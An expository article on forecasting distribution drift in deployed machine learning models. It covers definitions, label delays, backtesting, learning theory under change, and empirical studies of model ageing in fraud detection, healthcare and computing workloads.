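# Forecasting drift in machine learning systems before it happens

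## What drift is and what it means to forecast it

Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine learning model receives. For example, a bank trains a model on last year's card payments to detect fraud. This year, customers shop differently and thieves use new methods, but the model hasn't changed, so it makes more mistakes. Most organisations monitor for drift and retrain the model after they detect it. A smaller line of research tries to forecast whether drift is coming, what form it will take or how much it will reduce accuracy, so that organisations can prepare a response before it arrives.

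### What changes

A fraud model takes inputs x (the amount, the shop, the hour, the cardholder's recent spending) and predicts an outcome y, fraudulent or genuine. Write pₜ(x, y) for the joint distribution at time t, meaning how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. Drift has occurred between one period and the next when

pₜ(x, y) ≠ pₜ₊₁(x, y).

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition in its review of the field, and *DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a method that forecasts the next distribution. The joint distribution factors as p(x)·p(y | x) or as p(y)·p(x | y), and the factors correspond to different events at the bank.

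The inputs p(x) change when customers take up mobile wallets or buy more from abroad. The outcome rates p(y) change when fraud becomes rarer or more common overall. The dependence of outcome on input, p(y | x), changes when thieves switch tactics, so that a kind of payment that used to be harmless now often signals a stolen card. Real data streams mix these changes. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, covers more than 75 million online card transactions over three years and names both evolving customer habits and changing fraud strategies as causes of drift. A change in p(y) can also change p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, if the overall odds of fraud halve while fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before, the odds that any given payment is fraudulent also halve.

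In the narrow sense, "concept drift" means a change in p(y | x) only, but many papers use it for any change in the joint distribution. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists both "concept drift" and "concept shift" under both meanings.

Drift does not always raise a model's error, and it can appear to do so on some measures but not others. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, about 45% of its alerts are correct. If only one in 200 is, that share falls to about 29%, although the model's behaviour has not changed, and its overall accuracy rises from 98.8% to 98.9%. For this reason, Prati and de Faria (2026) monitor the share of frauds caught and the share of genuine payments let through in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. Neither share changes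 when only the fraud rate does.

### How it unfolds

In sudden drift, one set of conditions replaces another at once. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant that swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions alternate for a while before only the new ones remain, as when a reader takes up a new topic but keeps going back to the old one for a time. Gama and colleagues use "incremental" only for change through many intermediate states, such as a sensor wearing out, though other authors call that gradual too. In recurring drift, earlier conditions return, and the standard example for card payments is holiday spending.

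Recurring drift is the obvious kind to forecast, but some researchers would not call it drift. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define concept drift as an "unforeseeable" change and treat the fact that summers are hotter than winters as part of the concept. Lu and colleagues also describe drift as unforeseen. Under these definitions, a drift forecast is nearly a contradiction. The inequality above does not require drift to be unforeseeable, and Li and colleagues apply it to electricity load and solar irradiance, where daily and yearly cycles make some of the change predictable.

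Much of this dispute depends on the model's inputs. The December pattern in fraud is an ordinary regularity in p(y | x) if the inputs include the date, but it looks like drift if they don't. An ordinary model with the date as an input is therefore a simpler alternative to a method that forecasts seasonal drift.

### The reactive loop

Gama and colleagues describe standard practice as a cycle of predicting, diagnosing and updating. For example, a model scores a payment. When the true outcome (the label) arrives later, the system compares it with the prediction, then updates the model or leaves it unchanged.

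Many systems put a drift detector in the middle of this cycle. A detector compares recent data with a reference period, computes a measure of the difference and tests whether chance could explain it. One of the best known, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the model's error rate against two thresholds. The system starts training a replacement when the rate crosses the lower threshold and swaps it in when the rate reaches the higher one. Other detectors compare only the inputs, so they need no labels, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) notes that they are more prone to false alarms. They also cannot detect a change in p(y | x) that leaves no trace in the inputs. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) injected artificial drift into a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Label-free monitoring caught every case in which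 the inputs changed and missed the case in which only p(y | x) changed.

Some systems retrain on a schedule instead of detecting drift. Either way, the adapted model fits the period that has just ended but is used in the next one. Li and colleagues call this a "one-step delay". If conditions keep changing, each new model is already out of date when it is first used.

### How old the newest labels are

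Late labels make the lag longer. The bank's investigators learn some outcomes quickly by phoning the cardholders behind a small number of alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the vast majority of payments are labeled only after about a month, when the bank assumes that any undisputed payment was genuine. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Mastercard, puts the wait at one to six months and calls it a "blind period". In credit scoring the wait can be a year, because the label records whether the borrower goes bankrupt within a year.

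*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a compact way to write down what a system can know. Let oᵢ be the time at which the label of case i arrives, with oᵢ = ∞ if it never does. The labelled data available at time t are then

Sₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t}.

Suppose a bank retrains its model at the start of each month, using the labels that had arrived by the previous evening. Each label arrives after a delay of exactly 30 days. On 10 May, thieves adopt a new tactic.

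| Date | Event | Newest payment the deployed model has learned from | Age of that payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | New tactic appears | 31 March | 40 days |
| 1 June | June model goes live | 1 May | 31 days |
| 9 June | First labels showing the new tactic arrive | 1 May | 39 days |
| 30 June | Last day of the June model | 1 May | 60 days |
| 1 July | July model goes live | 31 May | 31 days |

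For 52 days, from 10 May to 30 June, the bank runs a model that has seen no labelled example of the new tactic. A detector that monitors errors and triggers retraining immediately could shorten this period, but it can't measure those errors until 9 June. The investigators' quick labels are of limited help because they mainly cover payments and cards the model already flags.

Measuring from the newest payment in the training data makes the gap between training and use look smallest. With a training window of w days, a delay of δ days and r days between retrainings, the middle of the training data lies w/2 + δ + r/2 days before the middle of the period of use. If w, δ and r are all 30, that gap is 15 + 30 + 15 = 60 days. Retraining more often reduces only the r/2 term, while a shorter window reduces the w/2 term but leaves fewer examples to train on.

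How much such a lag matters depends on the speed of the drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the length of the drift. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new conditions have taken over, but at a ratio of 2 they describe conditions that have already gone. A 30-day delay is therefore tolerable if the change takes four months, but too long if it takes two weeks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests an alarm that fires when a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) drops by more than 5%. With instant labels the alarm fires soon after the decline begins, with a one-week delay it fires several steps late, and with a one-month delay it never fires. The last result is mostly due to the simulation covering only about 33 days, but a real deployment that has to react within a month would have the same problem.

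### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

For the bank on 1 June, detecting drift means deciding from past payments whether something has changed, for instance between April and May. Estimating current accuracy means working out roughly how many mistakes the model is making now, before the labels arrive. A drift forecast is a prediction of what payments will look like in July, and a degradation forecast is a prediction of how many mistakes a particular model will make on them. Only the two forecasts have a horizon, a stated distance into the future.

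The word "proactive" is also used for methods that don't forecast drift. Sethi and colleagues train a second model to predict which of the fraud model's decisions are wrong, and they present this as proactive detection. It can give a warning months before the labels arrive, which is valuable, but it covers payments that customers have already made, so it estimates current accuracy. A simpler estimate uses the model's own confidence: if it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 should be right. That holds only while the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, and Solozobov points out that a change in p(y | x) breaks this match, typically making the estimate too high just when the bank needs it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) mentions detectors that watch the model's uncertainty for an early sign of trouble, but they too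 work from inputs already received.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) distinguish estimating the accuracy of an existing model from their own problem, which is forecasting the future performance of models that nobody has trained yet. They need this forecast because a decision to wait until August to retrain, for example, depends on how good the August model would be.

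A drift forecast also doesn't show whether the model will degrade. The bank may know that foreign payments will double in July without knowing whether its model handles them badly. Conversely, if the model has steadily lost a point of accuracy every month, the bank has reason to forecast further loss even if it doesn't know what is changing.

### What a forecast can be about

The most modest forecast identifies which of several known conditions comes next, so that the bank can reuse a model that worked in that condition before. A more ambitious forecast describes the next data distribution. Li and colleagues reweight past examples until they resemble the expected data, then train on the result. Other methods directly predict the model parameters that will suit the coming data. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, take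 a similar approach, estimating how far conditions have moved since the last usable training data and adjusting the parameters before each prediction.

The remaining target is the model's error. In a slightly simplified version of Regol and colleagues' notation, eᵢⱼ is the expected loss at time j of a model trained at time i. Their method uses the known past values to forecast future ones, then weighs those forecasts against the cost of retraining. The bank can use an error forecast to decide when to act, but not what to change, whereas a good distribution forecast supplies training data directly.

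### The baseline and the backtest

Each of these forecasts should be compared with the latest-model baseline, which is to train on the most recent labelled data and use the resulting model until the next retraining. This amounts to forecasting that nothing will change, much like the "tomorrow will look like today" rule that Gama and colleagues recommend as a reference point for time series. The baseline is hard to beat when drift is slow, because recent data then resemble the near future, or when drift is erratic, because a wrong forecast can do more harm than none. Beating a model left untouched for years shows only that retraining helps.

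The fair way to compare these methods is a backtest, which replays past data in time order and gives each method only what was available at the time. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles examples into training and test sets, so a method can learn from the conditions it is supposed to predict. In their stock-market experiment, Li and colleagues instead train a model on data from January 2009 to December 2010, test it on January 2011, and move forward a month at a time. They train their forecaster on the test months from 2011 to 2015 and evaluate it on those from 2016 to 2020.

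When labels arrive late, replaying the data in time order is not enough. A payment of 20 May must also stay unlabelled in the replay until 19 June. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that most fraud papers ignore this delay and assume that labels arrive regularly, for example every day. Zhao and Shen measured the effect of ignoring the delay in time series forecasting, where a model predicts the next H values and learns the full outcome only H steps later. They compared updating on the newest complete example with updating on the example from one step ago, which would require knowledge of the future. Mean squared error was 107% higher on average when the model was updated on the newest complete example. The gap ranged from 1% for one model on the electricity dataset ECL to nearly 800% for another model on a different dataset.

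Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as a sign of drift during the wait for labels. Some of it probably arises because the infeasible version uses the example from one step ago, which already contains all but one of the H values the model is about to predict. Either way, a backtest that provides labels before they would be available can make a method look twice as good as it is.

Even a clean backtest may contain few separate tests of a forecast. Regol and colleagues assume that a practitioner has at most 10 to 20 past datasets and models to learn from. Li and colleagues' experiment has five test years, which provide sixty months of data but only five observations for a claim about what happens every December.

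## What makes drift predictable in principle

No method can forecast arbitrary change, however much data it has. Suppose a bank has a perfect record of past payments and must label tomorrow's as fraudulent or genuine, and that there are two possible cases with the same payments but opposite labels. The history is identical in both cases, so the bank makes the same predictions, and each prediction is right in exactly one case. If the bank is 90% accurate in one case, it is 10% accurate in the other. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected accuracy is 50%.

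Ruling out an overnight reversal in fraud patterns is an assumption about how the world changes, even though such reversals are rare. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) argues that machine learning usually assumes either that the future has the same distribution as the past or that it changes adversarially, whereas many real problems lie in between. Forecasting drift in those problems requires something that stays fixed while the data change, such as the length of a cycle or the slope of a trend.

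Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, illustrate degrees of predictability with a colleague who tries to predict what a researcher will bring for lunch. If the researcher picks meals at random from a cookbook, no predictor can beat guessing. If the meals follow a fixed rotation, a good predictor can learn it. If they depend on preferences, the weather and earlier meals, the colleague can do better than chance but will still make mistakes. Morawski and colleagues measure the pattern by the mutual information between past and future, which is how much knowing the past reduces uncertainty about what follows. This limits how well even an optimal predictor can do.

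Their mathematics assumes a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour is the same no matter when observation begins. This covers change that follows a permanent pattern, but not change whose pattern itself changes. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) cites older proofs that, even under this assumption, no single method working from a finite past converges on the best forecasts for every process, even when only processes with finitely many states are considered.

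### An illustration with two opposite rules

In this invented example, one of two labelling rules applies at a bank each day. Under rule A, foreign payments are fraudulent and domestic ones are genuine. Rule B reverses these labels. The current rule stays in force the next day with probability q, and otherwise the other rule replaces it. A forecaster knows q and today's rule, and must label tomorrow's payments.

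A forecaster that predicts the rule will persist has an expected accuracy of q, and one that predicts a switch has 1 − q. Choosing between these predictions at random gives an expected accuracy between the two, so the best achievable is max(q, 1 − q). The latest-model baseline always applies today's rule tomorrow, so it scores q. In a long pooled history, each kind of payment is labelled fraudulent about half the time, so a single model trained on that history averages 50% whatever it learns.

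| How the rules change | Best forecaster | Latest-model baseline | Model trained on pooled history |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| q = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| q = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A switch exactly every ten days | 100% | 90% | 50% |

At q = 0.9, the rule changes on one day in ten on average, but the best forecast every day is "no change", so forecasting doesn't improve on the baseline. If the rule instead switches exactly every ten days, it changes just as often, but a forecaster that knows the dates gains ten percentage points. At q = 0, the rule changes every day and is perfectly predictable. The amount of drift therefore doesn't determine how predictable it is. The mutual information between today's rule and tomorrow's is 0 bits at q = 0.5, about 0.53 bits at q = 0.9 and 1 bit at q = 0, where 1 bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

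Late labels and longer horizons make the task harder. If the newest labels show which rule was in force h days before the day in question, the probability that the same rule applies is

(1 + (2q − 1)ʰ) / 2.

At q = 0.9, this falls from 90% at one day to 66% at five days, 55% at ten and almost 50% at thirty, so with a one-month label delay this bank's forecasts would be barely better than chance. At q = 0, the delay doesn't reduce accuracy, because the forecaster only needs to know whether h is odd or even.

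At q = 0.9, the chance of at least one switch in the next thirty days is about 96%. The forecaster can therefore be nearly certain that the rule will change during the month and still have no idea which rule will apply at the end of it.

### Slow change

Early theory assumed only that change is slow. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) derives limits on how fast the distribution of examples can change while a learner still reaches an acceptable error. Its upper bound on the error first falls in proportion to d/t, where d measures how flexible the learner's set of candidate rules is and t is the number of examples. The bound then levels off at a value proportional to d^(2/3)·U^(1/2), where U is the rate of change, because older examples reflect conditions that no longer hold. Halving this value requires drift to be four times slower.

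*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) covers slow change in both the inputs and the labelling rule. It describes a general-purpose algorithm whose long-run error is within a logarithmic factor of the best any algorithm can achieve, though finding a good model may still take too much computation. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which studies linear classifiers with noisy labels, describes the computational difficulty of learning under drift as poorly understood even for basic models.

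Slow drift favours the latest-model baseline, but slowness alone isn't enough to forecast where the data are heading. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni consider more specific restrictions in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*. In one, the labelling rule changes rarely but arbitrarily, so the learner can collect plenty of data between changes but can't anticipate the next rule. In another, the possible rules form a network, and the current rule can move only slowly from one to its neighbours. If thieves' current tactic has three neighbours in such a network, the next step has only four possible results, including no change, but the learner still can't tell when a change will come.

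Recent work shows how well a method can perform without prior knowledge of the pattern of change. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) studies flow matching, a way of training models that generate data, in a setting where each round's model must be deployed before that round's data arrive. The method trains several models on stretches of history with different starting points, then picks one at random, favouring those with low error so far. The paper compares the method's error with that of the best available model in each round.

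Let V be the sum of the distances between each round's distribution and the next. Over T rounds, the method's total excess error grows no faster than T^(1/3)·V^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the error from imperfect models and training. The average excess per round is therefore at most on the order of (V/T)^(2/3), which approaches zero only if the average drift per round does. Srikanth and Aggarwal prove a matching lower bound, so no method can guarantee a better rate for every sequence with that total drift.

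A method that uses more information about the sequence can do better. If the data alternate between two distributions, V grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes almost useless, but a learner designed for the alternation can train one model for odd rounds and another for even rounds.

### Predictable sequences

In *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012) show how a learner can benefit from good forecasts without relying on them. They treat the data as a predictable process plus adversarial noise. In each round, the learner makes a decision fₜ, observes an outcome xₜ and incurs a loss that depends on both. For example, fₜ could be how an investor divides money among stocks, and xₜ the stocks' losses that day. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single decision that would have been best to use in every round.

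Before each round, the learner also has a forecast Mₜ of the outcome. Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that

regret ≤ c·√(Σₜ ‖xₜ − Mₜ‖²),

where c depends on the problem and the sum adds up the squared forecast errors. In one of their algorithms, the learner keeps a base decision that it updates only with real outcomes. Before each round, it takes one further step from that base as if the forecast were already true, and acts on the result. When the real outcome arrives, the learner updates the base and discards the provisional step, so a bad forecast doesn't contaminate later decisions.

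Over 10,000 rounds, the square root of the summed squared forecast errors is 100 if every error is 1, and 10 if every error is 0.1. If the forecasts are useless, the bound is only about twice the usual one for learning without forecasts.

The forecast can be any function of the past. Repeating the previous round's outcome corresponds to the latest-model baseline, while using the outcome from k rounds ago captures a seasonal pattern. The learner can also average past outcomes from the same phase of the cycle, or take forecasts from an outside source. If it doesn't know which forecaster to trust, it can start with equal weights and reduce each one according to that forecaster's squared error. With 100 candidates, this adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the best candidate's sum of squared errors, apart from constant factors. This method requires seeing every candidate's forecast. If the learner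 can get only one forecast per round, the added term in the bound grows with the cube of the number of candidates.

Rakhlin and Sridharan measure regret against the best fixed decision, which is a weak standard under strong drift. If rules A and B alternate daily, the best fixed rule is wrong half the time, so a learner could have zero regret and be only 50% accurate.

### Prospective learning

De Silva and colleagues compare the learner with the best possible sequence of models instead. In prospective learning, a learner that has seen the data up to time t produces a predictor for every time, h = (h₁, h₂, …). Its prospective risk is the expected average loss over the whole future, given the data so far:

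Rₜ(h) = E[ lim sup (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(xₛ), yₛ) | data up to t ],

where the sum runs from s = t + 1 to t + τ, τ grows without limit and ℓ is the loss on one prediction. The lim sup is the ordinary long-run average when that average settles down, and otherwise the highest level it keeps returning to. Let Rₜ* be the lowest risk that any learner with the same data could achieve. De Silva and colleagues call a family of processes strongly prospectively learnable if some learner, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to Rₜ* with probability arbitrarily close to 1 for every process in the family. Weak learnability requires only that it beat chance by some fixed margin.

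De Silva and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that picks the sequence of predictors with the lowest loss on past data. For a finite family of processes, the learner's risk converges to Rₜ* under two conditions. First, the set of candidate sequences, which may grow with the data, must eventually contain sequences whose risk is close to Rₜ*. Second, each candidate's average past loss must become a reliable guide to its average future loss, for all candidates at once. They implement the idea by giving a neural network the time as an extra input.

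The theorem doesn't give a general rule for how much data is enough. For a process with a known period, De Silva and colleagues show that the learner can train a separate model for each phase, and that the data it needs grow at most in proportion to the length of the period. A bank with a separate model for each day of the week gets new data for all seven every week, but with a model for each month it must wait a year for new December data.

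They also prove that ordinary training on pooled history can fail completely. Their example is the q = 0 case, in which two opposite rules alternate. Every model that ignores time then has an error of one half, no better than guessing. In a milder example, the rules agree on two of three possible inputs and disagree on the third. A single model can then beat chance, but it can't match a learner that uses whichever rule is in force.

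The inputs can also alternate while the classes remain distinguishable. For example, two classes might have bell-shaped distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart, with both distributions shifting by two standard deviations in every other period. By De Silva and colleagues' formulas, the error of a model that ignores time then approaches 26%, compared with 16% for one that adjusts to the period.

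De Silva and colleagues tested networks on two opposite rules that switched every 20 steps, and on four image-classification tasks that cycled every 10 steps. The network with time as an input approached the lowest achievable error in both cases, while three methods that ignore time did far worse. These results are limited evidence against retraining, because the researchers froze each model and tested it on all later data. A bank that keeps retraining would make errors mainly after each switch, until its model caught up. Adding time in the wrong place in the image network raised its error by almost 20 percentage points.

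Knowing the time helps only when the pattern depends on it. In another experiment, the task switched at random, with a 10% chance of staying the same at each step. The network with time as an input did no better than one trained on pooled history, even when De Silva and colleagues gave more weight to the near future. The useful information in such a process is the current task, which the time doesn't reveal.

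The learner must also assume the right kind of pattern. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, gave networks the time either as sines and cosines or as powers (t, t², t³ and so on). The sines and cosines worked best when two rules alternated every ten steps, a task on which the powers performed poorly. The powers worked best when the task followed a steady linear trend. Over a short history, part of a slow cycle can look like a straight line, so a forecaster may fit the past well and then extrapolate in the wrong direction, and the same can happen when extrapolating a model's parameters.

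Even with the right pattern, Bai and colleagues' network needed about 250 examples to learn the alternation when it could revisit old data, and nearly ten times as many when it saw each example only once. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and De Silva, 2025) extends the work further, to learners whose own actions affect the future.

### Assumptions and hard cases

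The bank can make several kinds of assumption about what will stay fixed. The examples here are invented.

| Assumption | Example at the bank | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | Fraud rises every weekend | The cycle changes, or the history contains too few repetitions |
| A smooth trend | Mobile wallets gain one point of market share a month | The trend levels off or reverses |
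| A limited set of returning conditions | Thieves rotate among four known tactics | The order is random, or a fifth tactic appears |
| An observable cause | A shop reports a data breach, and misuse of its customers' cards follows | Thieves wait longer than usual, or never use the cards |
| A date known in advance | A new security check becomes mandatory on 1 March | Nobody has seen its effect before |

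These assumptions support different parts of a forecast. A fixed period can provide the date, direction and size of a change, but an announced date provides only the date, so the forecaster has to get the direction and size elsewhere.

A holiday is the easiest case, because the bank knows the date and can estimate the direction and size of the change from earlier years. But a forecast that copies last year's data for the same date will fail around Easter, because Easter's date changes from year to year. The bank can instead average past Easter weeks, which is the phase-based forecast that Rakhlin and Sridharan describe.

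Suppose the government announces in March that sales tax on electronics will rise on 1 October. The date is nearly certain, and the likely direction of the drift follows from ordinary economic reasoning. Some customers will buy early to avoid the increase, so the model's inputs will start to drift before October, with large purchases rising in September and falling afterwards. The size of the drift is much harder to forecast if there has been no similar tax change. Adding the date to the model's inputs doesn't help, because no past example shows what happens on that date.

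A pandemic is hard to forecast for a different reason. Another one is very likely within several decades, but the best forecast for any particular month is that none will begin, much as in the two-rule example with q close to 1. Once an outbreak starts, it is an observable cause, and the bank may have days or weeks to prepare for less travel and more online shopping. The size of the change still depends on how far the disease spreads and what governments do. Later waves may resemble the first closely enough for the bank to treat them as a returning condition.

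## How regular drift is in real data

Cycles, trends and known causes make drift predictable in principle. To find out how often they occur, researchers have to follow models or data long enough to see a pattern repeat, and few studies have done so.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common model types: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. Their 32 datasets covered weather in Basel, patient waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

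For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random launch date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. The relative error was

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since launch. Vela and colleagues plotted these values against the model's age, dT, and traced the median and the upper and lower quartiles.

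They report degradation in 91% of pairs but don't state how large a rise in error counts as degradation. They chose stable conditions, excluding datasets with gaps or abrupt changes and models that didn't predict well at launch.

The models aged in several ways. Some errors rose gradually, at a linear rate or slower, and occasionally fell again. Others stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to degrade, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases, the median error barely changed but the gap between the quartiles widened, so the results became less dependable.

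Some errors also rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the raw data showed no obvious seasons. On weather data, training a neural network on three months instead of a full year made this cycle stronger and its peaks higher. The yearly cycle is the clearest regularity in the study, and it occurs because a model trained only on summer data does badly in winter and recovers the next summer. Training on a full year of data weakens the cycle without any need to forecast drift.

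A frozen model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, so a lasting rise in error implies drift, even when nothing looks unusual in a plot of the data. Vela and colleagues argue that drift alone can't explain ageing, because one model can fail on data that another handles well. Their comparison shows that degradation depends on the model as well as the data, but not that it can happen without drift.

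### Common is not the same as predictable

Drift can produce a smooth ageing curve and still be impossible to forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quantity a model predicts moves up or down by one unit each month, with equal chances. A model frozen at launch keeps predicting the original level, and after k months the expected squared distance from that level is k. If unavoidable noise adds 12 to the mean squared error, the average relative error is 1 + k/12, so it doubles after one year and triples after two.

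Over many launch dates, this average forms a straight line, but nobody can tell whether the next move will be up or down. The line also describes individual deployments poorly. In about 23% of cases, the level is back where it started after twelve months, and the model performs as well as it did at launch. At most, the line could help an organisation decide how often to retrain.

The charts in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* have the same limitation, because they average over random launch dates. Vela and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model's error stays below double its launch value. They show this probability for two datasets, where it was not reliably high even for young models and depended on when the model was trained and how it was configured.

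### Outdated models and harder data

A rising error can also mean that an outcome has become harder for any model to predict, in which case retraining won't help. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) distinguishes this from a shift that retraining can fix by training a new model each year and comparing it with the previous year's model on the new year's data. It counts a shift only if the new model has a clearly higher AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't.

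The study covers 242 outcomes, such as diagnoses and abnormal lab results, in the insurance records of more than 1.6 million patients from 2015 to 2020. Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 98 (9.7%) showed a shift. Ji and colleagues also tested whether the old model did worse than it had the year before, a simpler check that is closer to the one Vela and colleagues used. This check flagged 72 combinations, but only 37 were among the 98. In the other 35, the new model was not clearly better than the old one.

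The simpler check also missed 61 shifts. For colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUC actually rose, but a new model did far better.

The 91% and 9.7% figures are compatible because Ji and colleagues tested only the effect of delaying retraining by one year, and they required a statistically significant AUC difference of more than 0.01.

Few of the shifts look like cycles or trends. The first pandemic year, 2020, accounts for 62 of the 98. All but four of the remaining 36 concern lab results, and some of these arose because laboratories changed how they recorded a test. Between 2017 and 2018, for example, laboratories switched to a different formula for estimating kidney function. When Ji and colleagues combined the results from both formulas into one outcome, the drift disappeared.

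In 2019, hospital consultations among patients with heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8% when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying for them. An insurer could have learned of this change in advance but would still have had to work out which models the change would affect.

Ji and colleagues also found an affected subgroup in 93% of combinations, but this figure is harder to interpret. Their algorithm looks for patients on whom the old model does worse, and it can use the outcome to define the group. Suppose two models differ only by chance, with one giving a certain kind of patient a 10% risk and the other 12%. Among patients of that kind who fall ill, the second model will look better in any dataset, with or without drift. This effect remains when the models are tested on new patients, so it may account for some of the 93%. A forecaster also couldn't use such a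 group, because nobody knows who belongs to it until the outcomes are known.

### Clinical models followed for years

The longest records of drift come from hospitals. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and followed them for nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse as all seven increasingly overestimated the risk.

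*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) extends the work to deaths within 30 days, starting from 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compares the two outcomes and reports that, for both, calibration deteriorated while ranking held up under every modelling method.

A forecaster could extrapolate a trend like growing overestimation. However, the pace varied enough that Davis and colleagues recommended updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, rather than only every six or twelve months. The agreement between the seven models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all applied to the same patients in the same years.

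Other clinical models have changed less. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) evaluates models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Their AUC did not vary significantly over the years. Calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium cases, but not enough to affect the models' estimated clinical usefulness.

The most recent record shows a faster decline. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, with no change to the models or their decision thresholds. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks have the right spread, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

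| System | AUC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from medical images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

All four systems declined gradually on both measures. Calibration usually declined first, although system D lost more of its ability to rank patients than the others did. The rate of decline was not consistent. The midpoint of the first phase is about three months after launch and that of the later phase is 12 to 15 months, so a straight line through the first two slope values would predict a later loss four to five times the early one. The actual later loss was only about twice the early one, so the straight-line forecast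 would have overstated it by a factor of roughly two to three.

Some of the early loss may reflect the move from validation data to live data, which happens only once. Kopanitsa also found that falling calibration was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in patient demographics. Hospital routines don't follow the calendar as flu seasons do, so this kind of drift is hard to extrapolate from dates alone.

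### Series that drift little or irregularly

Computer systems produce long, detailed records, but many of these show little drift. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied a model that the bank ING uses to forecast how much processor capacity and memory its machines will need over the next two weeks. Their data consisted of 16 time series from eight machines, covering February to November 2023. To see how fast the model aged, they trained it once for each series and never updated it.

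In most cases the error fluctuated but stayed roughly constant. For memory use on five machines, it rose gradually. On Machine 3, the error for processor use jumped in the first weeks and then fell sharply, apparently because the machine returned to its earlier behaviour. On Machine 5, the error was higher between weeks 20 and 25 for both processor and memory use. Extrapolating the recent trend would suit the five gradual cases but would have given wrong forecasts for Machine 3.

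How regular drift appears in cloud workloads depends heavily on how drift is defined. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) tested a method that updates a forecasting model only when an alarm fires. The alarm compares the average of the last 20 errors with the average error on earlier validation data. On unaltered test data from the Chinese company Alibaba, the alarm fired at 35 of 301 steps for one workload record, Machine, and at none of 301 for another, Container.

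Miao and colleagues describe the Container data as approximately stationary. Yet updating the model at every step cut its average error from 0.0312 to 0.0139 on Container, but only from 0.1652 to 0.1588 on Machine. The lack of alarms means that errors were no higher than during validation, but the model may already have been out of date or undertrained by validation, so there can still be a lot of room for improvement.

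The paper's main experiments use artificial drift, such as suddenly multiplying the data by 1.5. In that test, the frozen model's error on Container was 0.1289, about four times its error on the real data.

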